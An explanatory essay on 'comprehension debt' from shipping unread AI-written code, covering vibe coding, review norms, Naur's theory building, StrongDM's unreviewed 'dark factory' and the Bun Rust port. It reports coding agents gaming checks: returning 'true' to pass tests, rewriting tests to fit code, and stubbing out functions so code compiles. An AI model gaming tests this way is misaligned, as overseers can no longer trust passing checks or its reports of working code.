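# Comprehension debt and the approval of AI output nobody has read

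## What it means to ship work nobody has read

Comprehension debt is the gap between what a team's code or documents contain and what anyone on the team understands of them. Programmers took up the term as AI systems began to write code faster than people could read it. The gap can also arise when people use an AI-written report, contract or court filing without reading it, but most measurements concern software.

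Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants the shop's app to show customers their past orders. She describes the feature to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little supervision. The agent writes a few hundred lines of code, along with tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the code on a known input and check the output. One test might check that the code returns customer 12's three orders. All the tests pass. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that needs approval before it joins the main code. A colleague is responsible for code review, which means inspecting someone else's pull request. He sees tidy formatting, a clear description and a row of green ticks, and he clicks "Approve". The feature goes live that afternoon and works.

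Nobody at the shop can say how the code works, because the programmer and her colleague read only the description. If no test covers the case in which customer 12 requests customer 13's orders, nobody knows what happens then, and the checks pass whether or not the code returns those orders.

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a routine piece of web software that runs a database query and returns the result. He has the agent add tests and documentation. He is confident that the code will be right and does not review it, even when it is going into a system that other people rely on. Willison, who has 25 years' experience as a software engineer, admits he feels guilty about this.

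Reviewers approved changes without reading them before AI. But when a colleague had written the change, she normally knew how it worked, and the team could ask her. When an agent writes the change and the reviewer doesn't read it, there may be nobody on the team who knows how it works.

### Three kinds of approval

People use "approval" for three acts: allowing an agent's action, accepting a code change, and signing a document. They are easy to confuse, but they guarantee quite different things.

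An agent may stop mid-task to ask its user to allow or deny one action, such as editing a file or running a command. This request, called a permission prompt, is meant to keep the agent from doing damage as it works. A user who allows a command has accepted only that command and has not judged the code the agent will end up with.

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the manual for Claude Code, shows how much of this a user can hand over. In Manual mode the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets file edits in the working folder go ahead, for users who would rather look over the changes afterwards. In auto mode a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, and blocks those that go beyond the request or that seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode unless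 someone has chosen otherwise, so a person may now get through a long session having approved very few actions. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and is no replacement for review on sensitive operations. (Manual mode has a weakness of its own in approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many similar requests.)

Approving a change to code comes later and covers the finished work. Google describes the routine in a book on its own engineering practice. An engineer uploads a change, and a reviewer looks at the diff, a display of which lines the change adds and removes. The reviewer comments, and the author revises. Once satisfied, the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", asserting that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. Google also wants approval from an owner of that part of the code and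 from someone trained in the conventions of the programming language, though one person can often fill all these roles. Among the benefits of review, Google attaches more importance to whether people can understand a change than to whether it is free of bugs, which may surprise an outsider. An approval therefore partly certifies that someone understands the change, and the approvals at the shop fail in this respect.

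In its guide for code reviewers, Google tells them to look at every line they are assigned and to be sure they understand what all of it does. It makes an exception for "generated code", as opposed to code a human wrote, which reviewers may sometimes scan. Google presumably meant the repetitive output of older, predictable tools, but taken literally today, the exception would excuse reviewers from reading every line of most of what a coding agent produces.

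Some teams ask for less. On GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, *Pull request reviews* defines "Approve" only as meaning that the changes are ready to merge into the main code. A project's administrators can require such an approval before merging. GitHub's instructions in *Approving a pull request with required reviews* include a step for reviewing the changes after opening the list of files and before selecting "Approve". But a reviewer who skips that step leaves the same record as one who spent the morning on it. Programmers call an approval given without a review a rubber-stamp approval.

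Signing a document ties a named person to its text, often with legal consequences. One example is Rule 11 of American civil procedure, which governs papers that lawyers file in federal court. The syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc* (1991) quotes the rule as it then stood. A signature certified that the signer "has read" the paper and, after reasonable inquiry, believed it to be well grounded in fact. Courts had to sanction anyone who signed in violation of the rule.

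The current text, reproduced in Richmond's *Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (2025), no longer expressly mentions reading. A lawyer who presents a paper now certifies it to the best of her knowledge, information and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances. She could hardly inquire reasonably into a brief she had not read, but strictly speaking she certifies that she has checked it, not that she has read it. Company accounts follow the older pattern. Under the U.S. Code's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, the chief executive and the chief financial officer certify in each annual and quarterly report that the signing officer "has reviewed the report".

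The lawyer and the executive give their word that they have checked the text properly. They don't claim to have written it or to be able to rebuild it from scratch. At the shop, the programmer may have allowed dozens of commands and her colleague has approved the pull request, but nobody has given their word that they checked the code properly.

### Vibe coding

The best-known name for building software without reading the code is "vibe coding". Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, coined the term in a post on X on 2 February 2025 (O'Toole, 2025).

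Karpathy was describing his own way of working, with some amusement. In the post, which Willison (2025) reproduces in full, Karpathy says he talks to the coding tool aloud to save typing and asks it for small changes he is too lazy to make himself. "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," he writes. When an error message appears, he pastes it back in without comment. When the AI cannot fix a bug, he works around it or asks for random changes until it goes away. He says the code grows beyond his usual comprehension and he would have to spend a while reading it to catch up. He also calls the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", a limit that later users of the phrase tended to leave out.

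People began using "vibe coding" more broadly almost at once. By mid-March, Willison (2025) was complaining in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people applied the term to all code written with AI help. He argued that if a person has reviewed the AI's code, tested it thoroughly and made sure she could explain it to someone else, she is doing ordinary software development. His complaint had little effect on general usage. Collins made "vibe coding" its word of the year for 2025, and the definition reported in The Jordan Times' *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins dictionary* (2025) covers software development that uses AI to turn natural language into computer code, whether or not anyone reads the code.

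Programmers who wanted to restore the distinction tried naming the careful kind of work. In *Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) adopted the term "agentic engineering", which Karpathy himself had just suggested, for work in which agents write most of the code while an engineer plans the design, reviews every diff and keeps out any module she cannot explain. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, prefers "agentic programming" for much the same thing and keeps "vibe coding" for building software without looking at any of the code. He thinks vibe coding is best for disposable programs whose few users understand the risks.

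The term "vibe coding" is most useful in its strict sense of making software by prompting an AI and accepting the result without reading the code. Awkwardly, this means the line between the hobbyist and the professional depends on whether the professional actually reads the code. In 2025 Willison's "golden rule" for serious work was to commit no code he could not explain to somebody else. A little over a year later he was no longer reviewing every line, and he found it "quite upsetting" that the two ways of working had begun to merge. The programmers at the shop would probably say that they do agentic engineering, but by the strict definition they vibe coded their order history.

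### Why reading became the scarce step

Code review developed when writing code was slow. Osmani (2026) points out in *Comprehension Debt* that a senior engineer could read a junior colleague's work faster than the junior could produce it. One experienced person could therefore keep up with several others. With an agent, the junior can produce code faster than the senior can check it.

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, illustrates the mismatch with hypothetical figures: an agent generates 500 lines of code in five seconds, and an engineer needs thirty minutes of concentration to review them. At that rate, the engineer would need six hours, a long day of reading, to review what the agent produces in one minute. Nobody measured these figures, and real reading speed surely varies a great deal with the code and the reader.

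The one-minute comparison also overstates the problem in a way, because no team runs an agent at full speed all day and ships everything it produces. Daily output is a better guide. Willison describes a hypothetical programmer who goes from 200 lines of code a day to 2,000. Suppose that everyone on a team makes that jump, and that each person reads their own agent's code and reviews one colleague's. At Thoughtworks' reading speed, each person would go from 24 minutes of reading a day to four hours. That is just about possible, but programming would become mostly reading, and people would be strongly tempted to skim.

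Reviewers also learn less from skimming a project than they once did. A long history of changes, good documentation and thorough tests used to be decent evidence that somebody had taken care over a project, so a reviewer could read it lightly. Willison notes that he can now produce a project with all three in half an hour, and that he cannot tell by looking, even with his own projects, whether it is as good as one made with care.

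Thoughtworks, a consultancy, expects overloaded reviewers to either rubber-stamp the work or fuss over style. It provides no data to support this.

### Four views

Comprehension debt differs from the older idea of technical debt, which is the future work created by a shortcut in the code. A clumsy program that its author knows by heart carries technical debt but little comprehension debt. The code for the shop's order history, on the other hand, may be clean and well organised even though nobody there understands it. Osmani adds that people usually notice technical debt because work on the code gets slower, whereas a gap in understanding can grow while the tests still pass.

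People who accept all these definitions still disagree about whether the shop did anything wrong. Some say it has taken on a debt that will cause trouble when somebody has to change or repair the feature. Others say people no longer need to read code at all, provided that tests, automatic checks and actual use show that it works. A third group would have people read only the most important code, perhaps the code that handles payments or private data, and leave the rest to machines. Willison (2026) has since moved towards this middle position. He writes that the skill lies in verifying an agent's changes with confidence, which only sometimes means reviewing every line. Still others consider the argument about reading secondary, because they believe whoever signs a text must answer for it, however it was written.

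Part of this dispute is about responsibility, which measurement won't settle, but much of it depends on facts. If reviewers read what they approve, the debt may be small. If people can understand what an AI made without reading it closely, perhaps because they specified it carefully, they lose less by skipping the reading than it seems. "Debt" is the right word only if unread work leads to more repairs or slower changes later. And a team that has stopped reading still needs someone who can step in when the agent makes a mistake it can't fix, so it matters whether the team still has such a person.

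## The view that unread code is a debt

People who call unread code a debt often cite Peter Naur's essay *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur, a computer scientist, argued that programming mainly produces knowledge in the heads of programmers, which he called the theory of the program, and that the program text is secondary. If he was right, a team that accepts an agent's code without reading it gets the text but lacks the more important theory.

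### Naur's theory of a program

Naur took his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory of an activity if she can do it well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and justify why it is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, she can see how it resembles what the program already does, and therefore where it belongs. At the shop, she could say why cancelled orders do or don't appear in a customer's history. If the shop later wanted to list returned goods too, she would know whether to extend the existing code or write something separate.

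Naur thought documents can't replace this knowledge, and he gave an example. One group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger programming language. They received the annotated code, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases their proposed additions ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. These additions would have ruined the simplicity of the design. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simple changes that fitted the design. Other programmers later took over the second group's compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but so many additions surrounded it that it was no longer useful.

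Naur also argued from principle that seeing how a new demand resembles an old one is like recognising a face or a tune, and that nobody can write down the criteria for it. This is more debatable, and a few cases can't establish that no document could ever convey the theory. The compiler case is also awkward for anyone who cites Naur in defence of code review, because the second group were motivated programmers who had the whole text and still didn't get the theory. A reviewer who reads every line of a diff would presumably get less. Naur thought newcomers had to work closely with people who already had the theory, and when an agent has written the code there may be no such people.

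Naur considered a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice its death only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur called reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible", then softened this to costly and unreliable, since the new programmers would usually know something of the old team's thinking. He advised discarding the old text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, probably at no higher cost. By his definition the order history was never alive, because nobody at the shop had its theory, even on the afternoon it was released.

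### From technical debt to comprehension debt

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the debt metaphor to Ward Cunningham, who introduced it in 1992 for what programmers now call technical debt. In September 2025 Jason Gorman, founder of the software firm Codemanship, applied the metaphor to understanding. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits him with the term "comprehension debt". According to Gorman, teams accumulate this debt when they produce code faster than they can understand it, and they must later spend time understanding the code before they can safely change it. In the SE Radio podcast episode *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026), he advises teams on how to introduce AI tools and stresses that code should be readable even when AI writes it.

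"Cognitive debt", a near-synonym, originally described an effect on individuals. *The Comprehension Gap* traces the term to a study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. On 8 October, Willison (2025) posted a passage that applied it to programming and included a complaint about authors who had clearly only skimmed their own pull requests. In February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, used it in a blog post to describe an effect on whole teams.

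Storey's main example is a team of students on her entrepreneurship course who spent a semester building a product and shipped features quickly. By the seventh or eighth week, they could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed technical debt. When Storey dug deeper with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system worked together.

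This example covers only one team, and the diagnosis is Storey's own. She allows that the code might also have been messy, which alone could cause simple changes to fail, and she doesn't say how much of it AI had written. Still, the case looks a lot like Naur's account of a dead program, except that the whole team was still together.

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, adds that the students had not written down their reasons either. She calls this intent debt, the lack of any record of a system's goals, its constraints and the reasons behind it. Suppose the shop's lawyer wants orders hidden after seven years and nobody writes that down. A new employee couldn't know about the rule, and neither could an agent asked to "show all past orders". Storey thinks AI may well reduce technical debt, since it can tidy code and write tests, while adding to cognitive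 and intent debt. A programmer who writes code by hand, even bad code, has to form some idea of how it works, but she can accept an agent's code without forming any.

Storey is less strict than Naur. She expects a team to understand enough between them to change a system safely, but doesn't expect any one person to understand all of it. In *Cognitive Debt Revisited* (2026), she also spreads the theory across people, documents, tests, conversations, tools and AI agents, whereas Naur thought it existed only in people. If she is right, good records can reduce the debt, but if Naur is right, they can do little. She seems to recognise the difficulty, because she warns against AI-written documentation that gives a team the appearance of understanding. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes a prototype for making guided paths through a system's code, tests and design decisions. AI suggests the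 stops, but people choose and explain them, because Storey expects that effort to build understanding.

Some of Storey's readers replied that the problem is just poor engineering discipline, and that clear specifications, rigorous reviews and thorough tests would prevent it. She agrees in principle, but argues that AI makes new code so easy to produce that even a disciplined team has to hold back for its understanding to keep up.

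### Osmani's argument

Osmani makes the most detailed case that the usual safeguards won't close the gap. He starts by arguing that review used to do more than catch mistakes. A reviewer had to understand a colleague's pull request, and might uncover a hidden assumption or notice that the design clashed with a decision from six months earlier. This spread knowledge of the code to the people who would have to maintain it. When there is too much code to read, that stops, but the approvals continue, and the rest of the team takes them as a sign that somebody understood the code.

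AI-written code can look careful when it isn't, which makes this worse. Willison no longer takes good documentation and thorough tests as signs of care, and Osmani says much the same of tidy formatting. AI always formats code neatly, even when the code doesn't suit the system around it, so the reviewer at the shop had little reason to be reassured by the formatting.

Osmani relies heavily on tests in his own work, but he writes that "you can't write a test for behavior you haven't thought to specify." His example is an app in which users drag items across the screen. Nobody writes a test to check that a dragged item doesn't turn completely transparent, because nobody imagines that it might. A set of tests that covered everything a program visibly does would often be more complicated than the program. An agent that changes how a program behaves may also rewrite hundreds of tests to match.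 The tests then pass, but somebody still has to work out whether they all needed to change.

Readers also overlook things, but a person reading the order-history code has a chance of noticing that it never checks who is making the request, even if she had never thought of customer 13.

Some programmers propose reviewing a detailed written specification instead, and trusting the AI to turn it into code. Osmani replies that turning a specification into code involves many small decisions about unusual cases, errors, speed and how data is arranged. Two engineers who work from the same specification will write programs that behave differently in many ways. Neither program is wrong, but he expects many of the differences to matter to users eventually. A specification that settled all these decisions would be more or less the program itself, in a language no computer can run. Often nobody could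 write it in advance, because people find out what they need as they build. This is a good argument against relying on a complete specification, but a weaker one against specifying only the few things a team really cares about and accepting any result for the rest, unless Osmani is right that nobody can foresee which differences will matter.

He also says that nothing companies currently measure captures the debt. Speed looks good, the number of pull requests goes up, and tests cover plenty of code. He may be right, but the lack of a measure makes his claim hard to check. He cites an experiment in which programmers who used AI did worse on a quiz about the code, but it measured their understanding and not the later effects of poor understanding.

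### How the debt forms

Ahmad, of Karlstad University in Sweden, studied how the gap develops among students. Over eight weeks, 207 undergraduates in teams of four to six built an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting. They could use any AI tool, and ChatGPT was among the most common. Ahmad analysed the students' 621 ungraded diary entries and found four patterns that add to comprehension debt.

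He calls the most direct one black-box acceptance, and it fits the idea of a debt falling due more closely than anything else in the diaries. A student would paste a whole layout file into ChatGPT, describe how the screen should look, and use whatever file came back. This was quick, and it worked until a later stage of the project required changes. One student then "had a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax of language".

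In context mismatch, the student shows a chatbot a fragment of code and gets an answer that suits only the fragment. The answer doesn't fit the team's database or naming, so she has to adapt code she doesn't understand. One student rated GPT-4 the smarter adviser but found that Gemini had better insight into the project because it had access to all of it. Coding agents can also usually read the whole project, so this pattern has probably weakened.

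Dependency-induced atrophy occurs when students keep relying on AI after the early stage, when it helps them most. They stop reading documentation and working through errors on their own, and are then unprepared for harder tasks. One student called ChatGPT a "crutch" and tried hard to avoid it.

The last pattern, verification bypass, means accepting wrong output without a proper check, often because the student knows too little to spot the error. The error shows up when the program runs. Ahmad thinks the other three patterns contribute to this one, since a student who has learned little from the project has little knowledge to check the AI's output against. He therefore thinks that telling students to "verify AI outputs" is not enough.

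Some students used the same tools to understand more. They asked for explanations of errors and unfamiliar ideas, or discovered built-in functions. One student rewrote code from AI and made sure to understand it before using it. Ahmad concludes that the tools amplify whatever the student is after, whether speed or understanding.

He doesn't report how many students fell into each pattern, so we can't tell from this study which matters most. Diaries also record only what their writers noticed, which is a particular problem for verification bypass, because the trouble there is that students don't notice. Most of the students he quotes on it warn that AI makes mistakes or describe correcting its suggestions. The students were also beginners, some of them still learning the programming language. A professional would have less trouble with the syntax but might understand just as little of why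 an agent chose a particular design.

### Is it really a debt?

Osmani counts all the code that no human being genuinely understands. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines the debt more narrowly, as the accumulated gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding "required to perform current or future software engineering work". Suppose a programmer vibe codes a script to rename her holiday photos, runs it once and deletes it. By Osmani's definition, every line added to the debt while the script existed, but by the paper's definition there was never any debt, because there was no further work to do.

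Tavantzis and colleagues used their definition to review 76 sources, mostly articles by practising programmers. These writers report slower debugging, small changes that cause failures elsewhere, and engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust. One claims that a ten-minute repair becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. The review describes well what people who worry about the debt believe, but it can't show how common these problems are. Its search terms included "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", which were unlikely to find teams that are happy to ship unread code. Many of the accounts respond to the original post by Storey, who co-wrote the review.

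Calling this a debt implies that somebody borrowed. With technical debt, Osmani says, an engineer usually chooses the shortcut and knows roughly where it is. He thinks comprehension debt mostly builds up without anyone deciding on it, through hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study that includes interviews with practitioners, describes teams that knowingly put off understanding the code because it worked. One participant, faced with changes of 10,000 or 20,000 lines, said that people "have started to give up". Participants also felt that whoever submitted the code should check it. They have a point, because the programmer who prompts the agent saves time, while the work of understanding the code falls to the reviewer or whoever has to fix the feature a year later. That makes it less like a loan than what economists call an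 externality, a burden that someone's choice imposes on others. Some projects now guard against this. Armin Ronacher, a programmer, describes one called Pi that automatically closes pull requests from untrusted contributors.

The interest is harder to define. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2025) takes the principal of technical debt to be the work of cleaning up and modernising the code, and the interest to be the extra trouble that complexity causes in the meantime. By analogy, the principal of comprehension debt would be the hours of reading that a team skipped. But if the team does the same reading later, it has repaid only the principal, and if it deletes some of the code first, it has less to read than it skipped. There is interest only if the delay itself does harm. People might make bad changes in the meantime because they don't understand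 the code, or have to learn it during an outage. Understanding might also get harder to recover. Storey says this of intent in particular, because the reasons for a decision can be difficult or impossible to find later unless someone records them when they make it.

Understanding Data's *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable* (2026) accepts most of Osmani's description but disputes the metaphor: "Debt you can refinance at zero percent is not really debt." If a team can easily rebuild its understanding whenever it needs to, it loses almost nothing by waiting. AI might do much of the rebuilding by explaining code on request. It can explain what code does from the code alone, but when asked why the code is that way, it may "invent a confident-sounding reason", as one programmer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues puts it.

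A team could also follow Naur's advice to throw the code away and start again, which takes far less work now than it did in 1985. Storey lists reimplementation among her remedies. But Naur wanted the new team to solve the problem themselves so that they would acquire a theory. If an agent rewrites the order history in an afternoon and nobody reads the result, the shop will understand the new code no better than the old.

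The debt may never fall due. The shop may leave its order history alone for years and then replace it, in which case reading the code would have wasted a morning. But nobody there can know this in advance, because the due date depends on outsiders, such as the first customer who finds a stranger's orders in the app. In this respect unread code is more like an uninsured house, whose owner saves money every year unless there is a fire, than like a loan. The comparison may suit some documents even better, such as a contract that can stay in a drawer for years until a dispute arises and people need to know what every clause means.

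A team that treats unread code as a debt won't try to eliminate the debt entirely. Storey accepts that a team may take some on deliberately, and says her students were right to prioritize quick feedback on their ideas. She leaves open how much debt is acceptable. She also mentions people who think understanding the code is often unnecessary, since managers have always had to trust work they didn't do themselves.

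## The view that people need not read the code

Some programmers think reading AI-written code is a habit left over from when people wrote code themselves, and that it will soon die out. In *Read Less, Steer More*, ezyang (2026) describes coaching junior programmers who wanted to get better at reading their agents' output. ezyang advised them to read less, because anyone who treats AI output as code to read has "already lost the game".

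Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, accepts that unread code is a debt but defends it. He points out that people often borrow on purpose. A mortgage lets a family live in a house decades before they could pay cash for it, and a start-up may accept messy code to try out products quickly enough to survive. Financiers call this leverage, and it magnifies losses as well as gains. Haldar takes Naur's warning about dead programs seriously, but he sets it against abstraction, which hides details behind something simpler so that people can safely forget them. Nobody could write an app while keeping the operating system, the processor and quantum mechanics in mind. For Haldar, the skill is knowing which layer to understand for a given decision.

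This defence works best for a team that has chosen to take on comprehension debt and knows roughly how much it has. If Osmani is right that the debt mostly builds up without anyone choosing it, many teams can't justify calling it leverage.

People who want to stop reading code have four main arguments: nobody reads what a compiler produces, every team already depends on code it has never read, a team can check what software does without reading it, and an agent can explain or rewrite the code when necessary.

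### Nobody reads what a compiler produces

Hardly any programmer looks at the machine instructions that a compiler produces. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith, quoted in *Read the code* (manton, 2026), expects people to stop reviewing AI-written code too, because "these agents are the new compilers".

The usual reply, which manton also gives, is that compilers are deterministic: the same source code always gives the same result. *Worth Reading* (2026) adds that decades of bug-fixing have left them almost free of bugs. It isn't obvious that either point matters much. An agent may write different code each time it gets the same prompt, but the team keeps only one version, which is as predictable as code written by a person. Compilers also still have bugs. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created the programming language Zig, recalls that its makers stopped turning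 on one optimisation by default because they kept running into bugs in LLVM, the compiler software that Zig shares with Rust.

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives a better objection. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code, and everyone agrees that it is broken if it doesn't, but a prompt often has no exact meaning to preserve. If a programmer asks an AI to add error handling to a function, the AI might check the inputs, catch errors as they happen, return error codes or write to a log, and any of these would do what she asked.

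Trail of Bits, a security firm, argues that the problem remains even when the input is code. It asked three leading models to translate a tiny function from C into Python. The function adds one to a number, and all three models gave the same obvious answer. But whole numbers in C have a maximum size, and C doesn't define what happens when a sum exceeds it, whereas Python produces a bigger number. An exact translation would depend on what the original programmer expected to happen at the limit. The example is a bit unfair to the models, since most human translators would probably have written the same line, but it shows how much a request can leave unspecified.

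At the shop, the request left open what should happen when customer 12 asks for customer 13's orders, so the agent had to decide. A compiler never has to make that kind of decision, because the source code already settles it.

Defenders can reply that managers have always given programmers vague instructions and accepted the results unread, but a manager could ask the programmer what she had decided. A team could instead write down every decision in advance, but Osmani's objection to complete specifications applies here. The title of Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) sums up that objection. Haldar himself concedes that, in most cases, people can't yet throw away an agent's code and confidently regenerate it from the specification. He thinks they already can for some classes of apps, but doesn't say which. Small apps whose users would quickly notice and forgive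 a mistake seem the most likely candidates.

Dash (2026) would let agents' code go without inspection, like a compiler's output, only under certain conditions. One condition is that the tests include human tests with "a named, accountable party". Someone at the shop would then have to try the order history and answer for the result, even if she never saw the code.

### Every team depends on code it has never read

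The shop's app almost certainly relies on libraries, which are packages of code that other people wrote, and it probably also contains old code whose authors have left. If the team accepts both, it seems odd to insist on reading a few hundred lines about past orders.

Unlike AI output that nobody has read, a widely used library usually has a maintainer who understands it. The creator of Redis, a popular database, writes as antirez and argued in July 2026 that looking at code is now "suboptimal and often pointless". Yet he still checks all the AI-generated code that goes into Redis, out of respect for its users, many of whom will edit the files by hand. A company that uses Redis without reading the code is therefore relying on his review.

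Some projects also use review to train contributors. The Zig project bans contributions written with AI, and Willison quotes an explanation of the ban by Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation. Cro says that the main purpose of reviewing a newcomer's pull request is to help them become a trusted contributor, and that reviewing an AI's pull request does not do this, even if the code is perfect.

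Teams don't trust libraries blindly, either. *I still care about the code* (2025), by a technologist at Thoughtworks, says that most teams are nervous about letting a bot install new versions of their libraries. It suggests that programmers ask themselves how large a change they would release unread if they were on call that night.

A defender could answer that plenty of libraries have no active maintainer, and antirez thinks his own reading achieves little. He expects the latest models to find far more errors in his current work on Redis than he will. He also says that the code human contributors wrote in other Redis files is worse than the AI code he corrects. If he is right, a maintainer who reads everything protects users less than they assume, although users still benefit from having someone who knows the design.

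Old code is a weaker precedent. A system that nobody understands may have run for fifteen years, during which its users found many of its faults, but code that an agent wrote this morning has no such history. Many companies that own an old system like this would also pay to have its authors back.

### Behaviour can be checked without reading

The shop's customers care about what the app does, which people can observe without opening the code. Some teams now rely entirely on observing the app's behavior.

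StrongDM, a security software company, set up a three-person AI team in July 2025. McCarthy (2026) gives a first-hand account in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. The team's rules forbid people to write or review the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) places this approach at the "dark factory" level of automation, named after factories that robots can run with the lights off.

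The team made no progress without tests, but when it added them, the agents cheated. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", or it could rewrite the test to suit the code. So the team began to write scenarios, each describing something a user would do from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the code, where the agents writing the code can't see them. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of all runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

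StrongDM's software works with services such as Slack and Google Drive. Running thousands of trials an hour against the real services would be slow, costly and sometimes dangerous, so the team had agents build imitations of six of them. According to StrongDM's *Factory*, people's remaining jobs are to specify what the software should do and to correct the system that produces it.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the team in October 2025, when it already had working demonstrations. He was impressed, particularly by the imitation services, but surprised that anyone would build security software this way. The software managed people's permissions across several services, so a mistake could let the wrong person in. An average score like satisfaction is a poor measure of that risk, because most users will be happy if 99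 per cent of runs go well, but an attacker will look for the other one per cent.

In *The Dark Factory Verification Layer*, Crosley relays a broader objection from Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School that the method is circular, because the same kind of AI writes the code and judges it. If the writer and the judge misunderstand a request in the same way, the score will look fine. StrongDM has a partial answer. Jay Taylor, who built the imitation services, checked them against popular software that other people had written to work with the real ones. This check covers the imitations but not the judge. McCarthy doesn't report how often the finished software fails, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works. The method may also be expensive, since he suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI.

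OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a less strict version, in which people may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all the review. The writing agent checks its own changes, asks other agents for reviews and keeps revising until they are all satisfied. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Fowler's website, says that after five months the team had a real product with more than a million lines of code. OpenAI sells the coding agent that the team used, so it has an interest in the method's success.

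### The Bun port

The most detailed account of this way of working is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) by Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun kept leaking memory and crashing because Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems.

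Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data, which Rust requires programmers to be clear about. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw none of the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

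None of this code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then the basic commands, and then the failing tests. Bun's test suite contains about 60,000 tests, which make more than a million checks. The whole suite passed on 14 May, eleven days after the start, on all six types of computer that Bun tests on. Sumner made sure the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code. He estimated that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year. The AI use would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

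Sumner read quite a lot. He read over the guide, watched the agents' output for signs of trouble, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences, and compared "a lot of the code" with the original. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions and let them fix the code. For instance, the agents were replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins so that the code would compile, and writing long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

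But he can't have read everything. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at Thoughtworks' hypothetical speed would take about a thousand hours, and there are only 264 hours in eleven days.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke because of it. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a result and did necessary work. Rust leaves such checks out of the released version of a program, so the work was lost there, though it still ran in the developers' own version. A person comparing the two files side by side could easily have missed the error.

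Another regression looks easier to spot by reading the code. An agent had used 64 as a temporary value for a setting that should have been much larger. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. The change passed the tests and AI review, even though a comment right beside the number marked it as temporary.

Still, the port seems to have gone well overall. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. The first stable release of the new Bun followed later that summer.

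This was close to an ideal case for leaving code unread. The old program already determined nearly everything the new one should do, so the agents had far fewer decisions to make than the agent at the shop. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so the team could run them unchanged on either version. Sumner had written the original Bun, and he had the agents keep its structure. He says anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust. In Naur's terms, the team kept most of its theory of the program while replacing nearly all the text. The shop had no earlier version to compare with and no theory to carry over.

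Kelley asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch mistakes in a million lines of "unreviewed slop" when the same tests had missed so many bugs in the Zig code. A reasonable answer is that the tests mainly had to show that the new Bun behaved like the old one, and Rust's compiler could catch many of the memory errors that the tests had missed. But the 19 regressions partly support Kelley, and nobody knows how many others users have not yet found. Neither man is neutral, since Sumner works for the company that sells Claude and Kelley created the language that Bun abandoned.

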